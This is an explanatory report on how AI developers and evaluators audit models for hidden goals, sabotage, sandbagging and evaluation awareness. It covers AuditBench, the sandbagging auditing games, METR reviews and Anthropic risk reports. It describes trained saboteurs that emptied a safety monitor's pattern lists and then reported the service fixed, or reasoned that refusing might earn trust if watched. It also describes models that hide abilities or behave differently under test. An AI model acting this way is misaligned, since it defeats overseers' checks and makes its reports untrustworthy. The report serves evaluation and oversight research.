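### Automated auditors

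In July 2025, Anthropic reported trials of three auditing agents built from language models. One, the investigator, played the hidden-objective game using chat, interpretability tools (which examine a model's internal activity) and a search tool for the training data. It found the hidden objective in 13% of single runs. It tended to fixate on an early guess, so the researchers ran it many times in parallel and pooled the findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

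Four independent runs at 13% each would include at least one success about 43% of the time. If the researchers pooled more than four runs, either the runs tended to miss the same things or the pooling lost some right answers. The researchers had also used the same game to develop the agent, so it may do worse on an unfamiliar one. They found that the interpretability tools and the training-data search were key to winning, which fits the idea that the fourth human team failed because it lacked access.

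A second agent wrote evaluations for behaviours that researchers described to it. In 88% of runs, its evaluation could tell a model with the planted behaviour from one without it. Most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. The third agent held hundreds of conversations with a model without being told what to look for, and found seven of ten planted behaviours. It produced many worrying transcripts, which a person then had to review. Because there were only ten behaviours, the 95% interval around the 70% success rate is wide, from about 40% to 89%.

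Anthropic (2025) cited these trials in its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* to support its argument that Claude Opus 4 was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one interaction to the next. The company said its audit methods had caught the planted misbehaviour in both exercises it had run, and called this "prima facie evidence" that the audit could detect such behaviour.

If each exercise counts as one success, two successes out of two are compatible with a detection rate as low as about 34%. In the trials, the investigator depended on interpretability tools, but Anthropic made no significant use of them when it audited Opus 4, so the detection rate from the trials may not apply to that audit.

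### Anthropic's trial of its own audit

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether a lightweight version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model would catch a saboteur that had not been trained to hide. Anthropic uses Claude models to write research code, generate training data and monitor other AI agents, so a model that tried to harm the company could damage later models.

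The researchers built three saboteur models and used two benign models as controls. All five came from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with added knowledge of Anthropic's internal work. They trained the saboteurs on examples of a model sabotaging that work in realistic internal tasks.

| Model | What set it apart | Human auditor's verdict | Did it stand out in the automated report or scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
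| Internal Sonnet 4.5 | No further training | Benign | No |
| Constitution model | Documents based on the values Anthropic wants Claude to have | Benign | No |
| Coding and question-answering saboteur | Examples of subtle sabotage in both kinds of work | Saboteur | No |
| Coding and documents saboteur | Examples of subtle sabotage in coding, plus invented documents about why Claude turned on Anthropic | Saboteur | No |
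| Egregious saboteur | Examples of sabotage in coding meant to do as much damage as possible | Saboteur | Yes |

Before the audit, the researchers confirmed that the planted faults were present. A judge model looked for clear signs of sabotage, such as destruction that no honest mistake could explain. It found such signs in the work of all three saboteurs but not in that of the benign models. When the researchers asked it to look for subtle flaws instead, it found those in the benign models' work too. All five models scored about the same on tests of general ability, so the saboteurs had not become noticeably less capable.

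The researchers ran the audit with Petri, an automated auditor that simulates conversations and coding tasks with a model, and kept the settings of a real pre-release audit. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions, along with scores and a summary report for each model. Samuel Bowman, a co-author, then had two hours to judge blind which models were saboteurs. He does the same job in Anthropic's real audits.

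Bowman judged all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models. One benign model, acting as a monitor, gave a clearly false and misleading report, but Bowman couldn't find a second clear example. In a real audit, the team would have investigated this further before release.

Some of the evidence was blatant. One saboteur had to fix a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. It edited the monitor's lists of suspicious patterns so that they came back empty, then reported that the service was fixed. In another transcript, a saboteur refused when an employee pressed it to release a different AI model without authorisation. A grader that looked only at actions would have labelled the run safe. But in its reasoning, the saboteur mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and wrote that if this was a test, refusing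 might earn it trust and more freedom later.

Five correct answers are a small sample, and tossing a coin for each model would get all five right one time in 32. Catching all three saboteurs gives a 95% Wilson confidence interval of 44% to 100% for the detection rate, and raising no false alarms on the two benign models gives an interval of 0% to 66% for the false alarm rate. The three saboteurs also shared a starting model and much of their training, so they provide less information than three unrelated ones would.

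#### How the averages buried the evidence

Without Bowman, the audit would have caught only the egregious saboteur. The summary reports did not flag sabotage by the other two, and their average scores were no worse than those of the benign models. Yet their transcripts contained clear sabotage and even statements of intent. The automated auditor had nearly always flagged these correctly in its notes on individual transcripts, but it lost this information when it combined thousands of transcripts into one report.

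As a hypothetical example, suppose an auditor scores 2,100 transcripts from 1 to 10 for misbehaviour, and a benign but erratic model averages 2. A saboteur behaves the same way except in 20 transcripts, which score 10. Those 20 raise its average by less than 0.08. If scores typically vary by about 2 points between transcripts, chance alone would often produce a gap of 0.06 between the averages of two identical models. The auditor couldn't pick out the saboteur from its average, but would find the 20 acts of sabotage at the top after sorting the transcripts by score.

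Bowman read a selection of the highest-scoring transcripts and found a score for "unprompted bizarre behavior" especially useful. An evaluator who publishes only averages can miss a fault that the grader has already caught. Reporting the worst transcripts, or the number above a fixed score, takes little work and keeps that evidence visible. Someone also needs to check these transcripts, because a large enough set from a benign model will contain a few odd ones.

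#### Why the comparison model mattered

The automated auditor's success also depended on which model it used for comparison. The benign models in the trial misbehaved more than the version of Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic had released to the public. Compared with the released version, all three saboteurs would have stood out on their average scores alone, and Treutlein and colleagues say the automated auditor would have succeeded without human help.

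But the two benign models, which were erratic for reasons unrelated to sabotage, also scored significantly worse than production Sonnet. A rule that failed every model with a clearly worse score than production Sonnet would have caught all three saboteurs but also failed both benign models, so it could not have told the two groups apart. Without the benign models, the trial would not have revealed this problem.

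In a real audit, auditors would naturally compare a new model with the last released one, and a model as erratic as these saboteurs would attract attention whether or not it was a saboteur. A saboteur that otherwise behaved as well as a production model would be a harder test, but Treutlein and colleagues leave building one to future work.

Two other features may have made the saboteurs easier to catch. They sometimes sabotaged coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to notice. Some also stated their intentions when the auditor wrote the opening words of their reply for them. This technique may work only on models with this kind of training, but Bowman also found harmful actions by all three. The saboteurs trained on subtle examples committed clear sabotage in less than 1% of their responses in a sample of ordinary users' coding sessions, so the audit could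 catch faults that rarely appeared in ordinary work.

### AuditBench

The trial of five models documented one audit carefully but couldn't show how results vary across faults. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others depend on the situation, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers or favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy.

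Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on *demonstrations*, conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour, and others on invented *documents* describing an AI model that has it. They then trained all the models not to admit to the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Before this concealment training, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on demonstrations confessed on about 9%. After the stronger method, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

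An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It was told that each model had a planted behaviour, but not what the behaviour was. After writing 25,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words), it had to submit up to ten guesses, and another language model counted the run as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best set of tools.

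That best tool had a helper model write many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Giving the investigator the same ability without the helper left its success rate at about 35%, and in two-thirds of those runs the investigator never used the tool. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool can produce good evidence but the investigator doesn't seek it out or understand it. For example, one interpretability tool pointed to competitive programming in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

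Results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, which the best tool's overall success rate of 58.0% does not show. On models trained on documents, that tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the weaker concealment training and 82.6% after the stronger. Because the four groups of models are equal in size, the overall rate implies an average of only about 31% on models trained on demonstrations. On demonstration models with the stronger concealment training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 did worse than chat.

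Detection rates also varied by behaviour. Ordinary chat revealed a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but scepticism about AI regulation in only one of 16 runs on a document-trained model with the weaker concealment training.

If every run had an independent 35.5% chance of success, five runs would find about 89% of the behaviours. For a behaviour that the investigator finds in one of 16 runs, five runs would find it only 28% of the time. Changing the tool helped much more than repeating runs would have. With a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words, the investigator found the scepticism about regulation in 14 of 16 runs. With the best tool, it found the scepticism in 15.

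Tools could also mislead the investigator. When the researchers altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest, the model often reported faults it didn't have. The investigator pursued these false reports, and its overall success rate fell to 22.3%.

The 35.5% and 58.0% figures are not detection rates in the sense of the earlier sections, because every model in the trial had a planted behaviour. They cannot show how often the investigator would report one in a normal model. With ten guesses, the investigator could also be right by chance. A dummy investigator that always guessed flattery, deference to the user and self-promotion would be right about three of the 14 behaviours, or 21% of runs, without looking at the model. But a stronger investigator with more time would probably do better than Haiku 4.5. The comparisons between tools and between kinds of training are more useful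 than the totals.

### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

All these results come from faults that researchers planted. Critics object that a fault arising in ordinary training might be much harder to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the internal activity of 33 models with planted behaviours to that of the original models, and found clear traces of the training. An audit that relies on these traces might miss a fault that training had spread more widely.

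Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They gave small models three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. They used seven training methods and adjusted the amount of training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Differences in how easily tools found the habit should then come mostly from how the model learned it.

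The differences were large. One of the seven methods worked the habit into a stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how an unwanted habit might arise by accident. These models scored lowest or nearly lowest with two of the four interpretability tools. Szablewski and colleagues also made "students", models that learned a habit by imitating the replies of another model that had it. A tool that answers questions about a model's internal activity led to a correct identification of the habit 41.1% of the time for the directly trained models and 16.3% for the students.

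The other methods had no consistent order of difficulty, and the order sometimes changed with the starting model. Mixing in unrelated training data, which researchers had expected to hide a habit, lowered that tool's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The tools generally worked best when they could compare a model with its original version, but auditors of a new frontier model may have no clean version.

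The study shows that an interpretability tool can look much better when a fault is planted one way rather than another, even if the resulting models behave alike. It tested only these tools, not whole audits, on models of about a billion parameters with harmless habits, so it doesn't show how hard it would be to find a real tendency to sabotage in a large model.

Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. Anthropic reported in its risk assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 that small changes to the company's usual training had not readily produced models with subtle or consistent bad goals. One model that learned to misbehave through a more natural process did so erratically. Others, trained to lie about certain subjects, easily admitted it when pressed. The model in the hidden-objective game needed heavy-handed training to acquire its goal and a further round to stop it confessing.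 If accidental faults tend to be crude, the concealed ones in AuditBench may be unusually hard to find. However, most of these experiments used older and weaker models, and a more capable one might hold a goal more consistently.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which covers models that deliberately underperform, raises the possibility that real sandbagging models would not think of themselves as underperforming on purpose. If so, a method that relies on getting a model to confess would reveal little.

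Defenders of these trials reply that an audit that misses easy faults has already failed. This argument works well for trials with the overt saboteurs, which had no training in evading the audit and sometimes left plain evidence in the transcripts. If Bowman had cleared them, the audit would have been inadequate however natural or artificial they were. The automated auditor failed this test on two of three saboteurs, and Anthropic learned that it still needed a person to read the transcripts.

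The reply is weaker when the fault may not be easy to find. If an audit misses the fault in one of AuditBench's most thoroughly concealed models, the audit may be poor, or the fault may be harder to find than any that would arise by accident. The difficulty of a fault can also vary with the tool and the starting model, as it did in the results of Szablewski and colleagues. Developers can address this by testing the same audit on several kinds of fault, planted in several ways, as Szablewski and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues both recommend.

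### What a caught saboteur licenses

Treutlein and colleagues conclude that their audit would probably detect a current Claude model that was overtly trying to sabotage Anthropic. The trial is reasonable evidence for that claim, provided that the model sometimes commits clear sabotage in the kinds of task the audit simulates and a person reads the worst transcripts. A company that dropped the human review could not cite the trial as evidence for its own audit, and neither could an outside auditor with less access or different scenarios.

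The trial provides little evidence about whether audits can catch a model that deliberately does slightly worse work and makes it look like honest error. There may be nothing incriminating in any single transcript, so reading the worst ones may not help. Auditors would have to compare the model's average performance over many tasks with what it could do if it tried, because this kind of sabotage may be visible only in averages, even though averages hid the overt saboteurs. Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their automated auditors make such comparisons effectively.

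Audits also struggle to detect faults with a narrow trigger. Researchers have trained models to push users towards extreme acts in support of a particular politician, but only under narrow conditions. Auditors who didn't know which politician to ask about could hardly tell these models from normal ones, and detection remained low even when they did know. Anthropic also expects narrowly targeted misbehaviour to be especially hard to catch.

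Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 reflects some of these limits. Anthropic considers the audit enough to rule out dangerous, coherent goals "with high but not perfect confidence", and assumes that rarer misbehaviour may remain in situations it hasn't tested. The saboteur trial supports the first judgement only for goals that a model doesn't try to hide. For hidden goals, Anthropic separately claims that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to conceal them from the audit. It bases this claim partly on the model's mistakes in complex tasks, such as getting dates wrong and accidentally deleting files, and that evidence will weaken as models become more reliable.

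## Find out whether a low dangerous-capability score reflects the model's real limit

When a model rarely succeeds at a dangerous task, such as breaking into a simulated company network, its developer concludes that it lacks the ability. Although one success would prove that the model can do the task, a failure proves only that it didn't do it with the prompts, tools and limits it had in that test. To show that the model lacks the ability, evaluators have to rule out every other likely reason for failing.

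### Weak set-ups and small budgets

*Elicitation* is the work of bringing out a model's full ability. It includes writing better prompts, supplying tools, allowing more time and sometimes training the model further. When evaluators do it badly, the model may give up too early or put a correct answer in the wrong format, which a real user could easily fix.

A weak test set-up can make a model score far below its real limit. Meta once ran some cybersecurity tests this way, and other researchers with a better set-up raised the score on one group of tests from 5% to 100%. The model still had no dangerous hacking ability, but Meta's low scores were poor evidence of that.

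Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 3.7 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and reported a score of 0.24, compared with 0.21 for the older Sonnet 3.6. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI agents, had earlier reported 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. If they are roughly comparable, the difference in set-up changed the score about ten times as much as the switch to the newer model did.

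A *control task* can catch the worst of these problems. It uses the same tools as the real test but is easy enough that the model should certainly solve it. In the network example, evaluators might give the agent a password and ask it to log in to one machine and read a file. If the agent fails, something is probably wrong with the tools. A control task won't reveal a set-up that works but is mediocre, so evaluators can also ask a second team to spend a few days trying to raise the score. If the team succeeds easily, the first score wasn't the model's limit.

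The score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because it expected someone could easily improve a model with a 10% success rate. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

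Whether to use a single-attempt score or one that allows retries depends on the claim. A hacker can usually see whether an attack worked and try again with little effort. Someone following a faulty laboratory procedure may lose weeks before finding out, so a single-attempt score may better reflect that person's experience.

Evaluators can find out whether the budget was too small by plotting the score against it. Suppose that the developer's threshold is 20%, and that two agents get these scores on the network test:

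| Budget per task | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 4% | 4% |
| $20 | 7% | 7% |
| $40 | 10% | 8% |
| $80 | 13% | 8% |

An evaluator who stopped at $20 couldn't tell the agents apart. At $80, Agent B's score has levelled off, but Agent A still gains three points each time the budget doubles. At that pace, Agent A would cross the threshold between $320 and $640, which many criminal groups could afford. Agent B's flat curve is better evidence of a limit, though that limit could still come from its tools rather than the model. For example, an agent that forgets its early steps on long tasks will stop improving, however large its budget, until someone gives it a way to keep notes.

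### Refusals and tasks that nobody could solve

Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 hacking tasks and solves eight of the other 40. Its score is 8%, but it solved 20% of the tasks it tried. If it could have solved all the tasks it refused, it would have scored 68% without the refusals. The 8% score depends on both the model's ability and its refusal training, but only the ability matters once an attacker gets past the refusals.

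This is the reverse of the phone agent's case, because here a model that is being cautious can look incapable. The usual check is to test a version of the model that has had no refusal training. If evaluators can't do that, they should at least report refusals separately and give the score both with all refusals counted as failures and with all counted as successes. They also need to read some of the answers, because a model can refuse without saying so by giving a vague or watered-down answer, which a grader will mark as a failed attempt.

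Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that training a model not to refuse may remove only its open refusals and leave hidden underperformance in place.

Some tasks are impossible for any model because they contain a mistake. A server may never start, or the instructions may leave out a password. If a quarter of the tasks are broken in this way, a model that scores 45% overall has solved 60% of the solvable ones, which would put it above a 50% threshold instead of below it.

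To find broken tasks, evaluators can write a *reference solution*, a sequence of steps known to solve the task, and run it in the same environment with the same grader. Having skilled people attempt the task is slower, but it also shows whether people can solve the task from the instructions alone and provides a baseline for the model's score. A score of 30% is close to expert performance if experts get 35%. It also helps to read the transcripts of some failed runs, because a grader that accepts the reference solution may still reject other correct solutions.

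### Models that hide what they can do

A model may also perform below its real ability on a test, which researchers call *sandbagging*. It might do so to avoid restrictions, because someone trained it to fool evaluators, or by accident. For example, a clumsy attempt to remove a dangerous skill might leave the skill in place but stop the model from showing it.

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether evaluators could catch models that hide their abilities. A red team prepared five models based on existing open ones. Two sandbagged, and the other three were honest but had harmless oddities that might look suspicious. Each sandbagger had to score at least ten percentage points higher on some test once the researchers removed its restriction, which showed that it had been withholding an ability it had. A blue team of three or four people then tried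 to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity for signs of deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly, because it flagged all three honest models and missed one of the two sandbaggers.

In the second phase, the team had 80 more person-hours and could also train the models. It caught the sandbagger it had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly. Calling every model a sandbagger would have done equally well, and calling them all honest would have got three right.

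The training worked much better than the verdicts suggest. A single correct demonstration of how to answer a test question restored full performance in every sandbagger. But the training sometimes raised honest models' scores too, so a higher score didn't show whether a model had been sandbagging.

An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do doesn't have to find out whether it is sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. If training on one demonstration raises an honest model's score from 40% to 50%, then 40% was too low an estimate of its ability. The rise would be a false alarm in a test for sandbagging, but the higher score is still a better estimate of what the model can do. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, and treat detection as a problem for further research.

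Evaluators still have to check that a rise in score isn't noise. The natural method is McNemar's test, which Taylor and colleagues used to confirm that their sandbaggers were underperforming. It compares results on the same questions before and after, and counts only the questions where the result changed. Suppose a model goes from 40 right answers to 50 out of 100. If 14 answers changed from wrong to right and four from right to wrong, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If 20 changed to right and ten to wrong, the figure is about 10%, and the evaluators should test more questions before drawing a conclusion.

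The demonstrations had to come from the test in question. Training the models on other tests, where they had not been underperforming, did not reliably restore the hidden ability, and neither did training them not to refuse. The blue team took its demonstrations from a stronger model, which a company testing its most capable model would not have. People would have to write the answers instead, and perhaps nobody can do that for an open-ended task such as designing a new attack.

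Taylor and colleagues also warn that their sandbaggers may have been easier to restore than models that underperform because of goals of their own. But they may have been harder to detect than an accidental sandbagger, because the red team trained them directly and they didn't need to reason about hiding. The results show that a competent team with a few weeks of working time can fail badly at detecting sandbagging, but they don't give a reliable detection rate, because they come from a single blue team and only ten models across a practice game and the final one.

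If a model reasons in writing before it acts, evaluators can check that reasoning for signs of a plan to underperform. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes such a review of OpenAI's GPT-5. An AI system reviewed the model's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that strategic underperformance was unlikely. The review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the measured capabilities weren't misleading. These checks require evaluators to trust the model's written reasoning and the developer's answers.

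Developers sometimes argue that a model can't hide much. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic says its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and lists the possibility that this is wrong among the report's limitations. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks the claim is probably true for now but points out a circularity. Much of the evidence is that models do poorly on tests of skills such as reasoning without writing the reasoning down, but a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise those tests and do poorly on purpose. He adds that other evidence in the report is somewhat reassuring.

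### Tests that can no longer rule anything out

Evaluators often choose a test task that is easier than the harm they worry about. If a model can't break into a small practice network, it almost certainly can't break into a well-defended company. But if it does break into the practice network, the test doesn't show whether it could also break into the company. These tests stop being useful as models improve, because a model eventually passes them and evaluators can no longer use them to rule out the harm.

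Anthropic reached that point with its tests of whether models could do AI research on their own. In its February 2026 risk report, the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D) in any field. Most of its autonomy tests were already saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, examined that argument.

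The key question in the survey was whether Opus 4.6 could, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest answer staff could give was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 45% would have ticked the same box, so even a unanimous result couldn't have shown that the chance was very low.

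Five of the 16 participants gave a different answer at first, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. According to METR, one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic could accurately say only that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct its claim.

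METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five staff, but had no particular reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them. However, Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so mistaken answers that implied less risk went unchecked. This resembles rerunning a test after each fail and keeping the pass. The survey also opened by telling staff that it was a main input to the decision, and asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents, and either an option such as "<1% chance" or a free choice of percentage.

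METR also raised an objection that better survey answers wouldn't have addressed. Anthropic had claimed that its models couldn't fully automate AI research. METR argued that research could still speed up enormously, with many of the same risks, if models did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied heavily on evidence from outside the report, including its own evaluations and the fact that people had used the model for months and no one had credibly reported it automating a dangerous field of science. Evidence from this kind of use is valuable, but it is available only after release.

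A month later, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, chosen to give a quick upper bound on the model's ability. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. METR concluded that the tasks could not provide an upper bound, and that it would need to build more hard ones to get a bound from testing alone.

It still judged, based on other evidence, that Mythos 5 was "likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D" for frontier projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices about what to measure in an open-ended research task. Its results also fitted the trend set by earlier models, as a little extra information from Anthropic also suggested. This evidence is reasonable grounds for a best guess, but it is much weaker than a failed test, because a better set-up might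 avoid the mistakes and the trend can change.

Tests that Opus 4.6 had already saturated couldn't show the limits of the stronger models in Anthropic's August report either. The remaining measures can give conflicting results, as they did for one of those models, which Anthropic calls Model 2 and uses only internally. Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on a general index of ability, or about a month of progress. But on a measure of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. He guesses that the general index understates Model 2's ability because Anthropic built the model for internal work.

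In August, Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for automated AI research, and debate shifted to how much AI was speeding up the company's work. Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private report that METR read. The private report gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed two. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

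METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low catastrophic risk. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR also made its own estimate of the pace at Anthropic, and most of its team judged that, by October 2026, the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Its main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, and other assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With uncertainty that wide, nobody can use the estimate to show whether the speed-up is above or below two. A company that has to prove it is below that threshold would therefore act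 sooner than one that waits for proof that it has crossed it.

Readers can't check much of this themselves. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR also worked from records and interviews, without trying the unreleased models.

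The problem extends to public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. One response is to observe AI research directly instead of building harder tests. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes tracking the share of AI research that AI performs, and plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data. Such figures can show that a model has gained an ability, but they can't show, before the model is used, that it lacks one.

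### Whether companies explain their conclusions

In 2025, a critic complained that safety reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic gave test results without explaining why the results indicated safety. The problem was worst for biology and hacking, where the scores often looked high.

OpenAI published results from four biology tests of o3. It described the first test as close to saturation, and on the other three o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI said its models were on the verge of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but did not explain why o3 hadn't already reached that level. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice biology tests without comparing them with human scores. Anthropic said Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds, but did not explain what the thresholds meant for many of the tests, or which tests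 its conclusion depended on. When it reported on the Claude 4 models, it also did not mention that it had earlier described one biology test as too saturated to rule anything out for Sonnet 3.7.

OpenAI ruled out dangerous hacking ability partly because its models did not do well enough on professional-level hacking challenges, yet one of its systems solved 70% of them. Anthropic gave no scores for Claude Opus 4 on three simulated networks, but wrote that it generally did better than its predecessor, which had already beaten two of them. Google DeepMind's hacking scores looked low enough to suggest safety, but the company hadn't said what score would have changed its mind.

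A company has good reason to withhold the questions from a bioweapons test if they might help someone build a weapon, but that doesn't explain a missing threshold or a missing comparison with experts. A company may well be right that its staff weighed many results together and that no single score decided the matter. But readers then need to know roughly how the staff weighed them, because otherwise no result could count against the conclusion. The critic was not arguing that the models were dangerous, and they could be safe even though the published evidence doesn't show it.

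Anthropic's later reports address part of this criticism. Its 2026 risk reports set out an argument claim by claim, so METR could identify which steps it disputed. Mowshowitz writes that the August report replaced simple thresholds with more detailed ones and disclosed much that Anthropic did not have to reveal. But he worries about the new threshold for novel biological weapons, which covers only a model's ability to substitute for scarce human experts, not other ways it might help. He also expects companies to adjust a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, which would weaken the reason for setting one in advance.

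When a company can no longer show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, its case for safety has to depend on safeguards, so lapses in them become more serious. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) covers one such lapse, which became known through the August report.

### Decide what the low score supports

Evaluators can apply the checks in an order that puts the cheapest first:

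1. Run the reference solution and the control task. If either fails, the score supports nothing until someone repairs the test.
2. Count the refusals and test a version of the model that doesn't refuse. If there is no such version, and the refused tasks could have lifted the score past the threshold, the score supports nothing about ability.
3. Plot the score against the budget, up to the most that the claim covers. If the curve is still rising towards the threshold, the score supports only "did not under these conditions".
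4. Train the model on a few correct demonstrations and test it again on new questions. If nobody can do this, the conclusion remains "did not under these conditions", though reading the model's reasoning can make sandbagging less likely.
5. Ask whether someone could cause the harm without being able to do the task. If so, a low score may support "cannot do this task", but it doesn't rule out the harm.

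A score that stays low through all five supports the claim that the model cannot do the task when used by people with the resources that the evaluators tried. The score should also be well below the threshold, because people keep finding better ways to use existing models. On RE-Bench, two set-ups for the same model produced scores 0.30 apart. A margin of 0.05 is therefore too small, because an outsider with better tools could push the model's score over the threshold.

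## Check whether the model behaves well because it recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, and many recent models show more of it than their predecessors. A model that recognises a test may hide what it can do if the test measures capability, or behave better than it would in ordinary use if the test measures propensity. But if a model would do the same thing whether or not it suspected a test, its pass is still good evidence.

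### Three things to measure

People use "evaluation awareness" for three things that don't always occur together: a model can tell a test from real use when asked, it mentions unprompted that it might be in a test, or it acts differently because it suspects a test. Only the third can make a pass meaningless, and it is the hardest to measure.

| What the model does | How to measure it | Main weakness |
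|---|---|---|
| Tells tests from real use when asked | Show it records of both and ask which are tests | The question may create the suspicion |
| Mentions a test unprompted | Search its reasoning and replies for such remarks | Misses suspicions it doesn't write down |
| Acts differently because of the suspicion | Make the situation seem more or less like a test, or suppress the recognition, and compare how often it misbehaves | The change may affect behaviour for other reasons |

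The first two measurements can give very different figures. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 through 100 simulated hacking challenges at the UK AI Security Institute. The model's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified an alignment test. Neither figure shows whether recognising the test changed the model's behaviour.

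Evaluators who ask a model to identify tests also need to include records of real use, because a model that calls everything a test would spot every test. Searching for unprompted remarks about being tested works only if evaluators can see the model's reasoning. An average can also hide differences between scenarios. Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the company's main behavioural tests. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, it did so most often in scenarios on topics such as resisting shutdown, where a false pass would be most dangerous.

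Interpretability tools can detect some suspicions that a model doesn't write down. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an automated investigator used such tools to review transcripts from Anthropic's audit, and a judge model scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this was linked to a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

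The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, recognising the test changed the model's behaviour. The objection seems right, because a judge's finding that recognition is linked to a choice doesn't establish what the model would have chosen if it hadn't recognised the test.

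### A simulated research lab

Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage in the UK institute's case study of four models, and they also measured whether the models recognised the test. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5. Each played a research assistant inside an AI company and was given tasks such as producing training data to make a model less inclined to preserve itself. An assistant that objected to the goal could have done the work badly on purpose.

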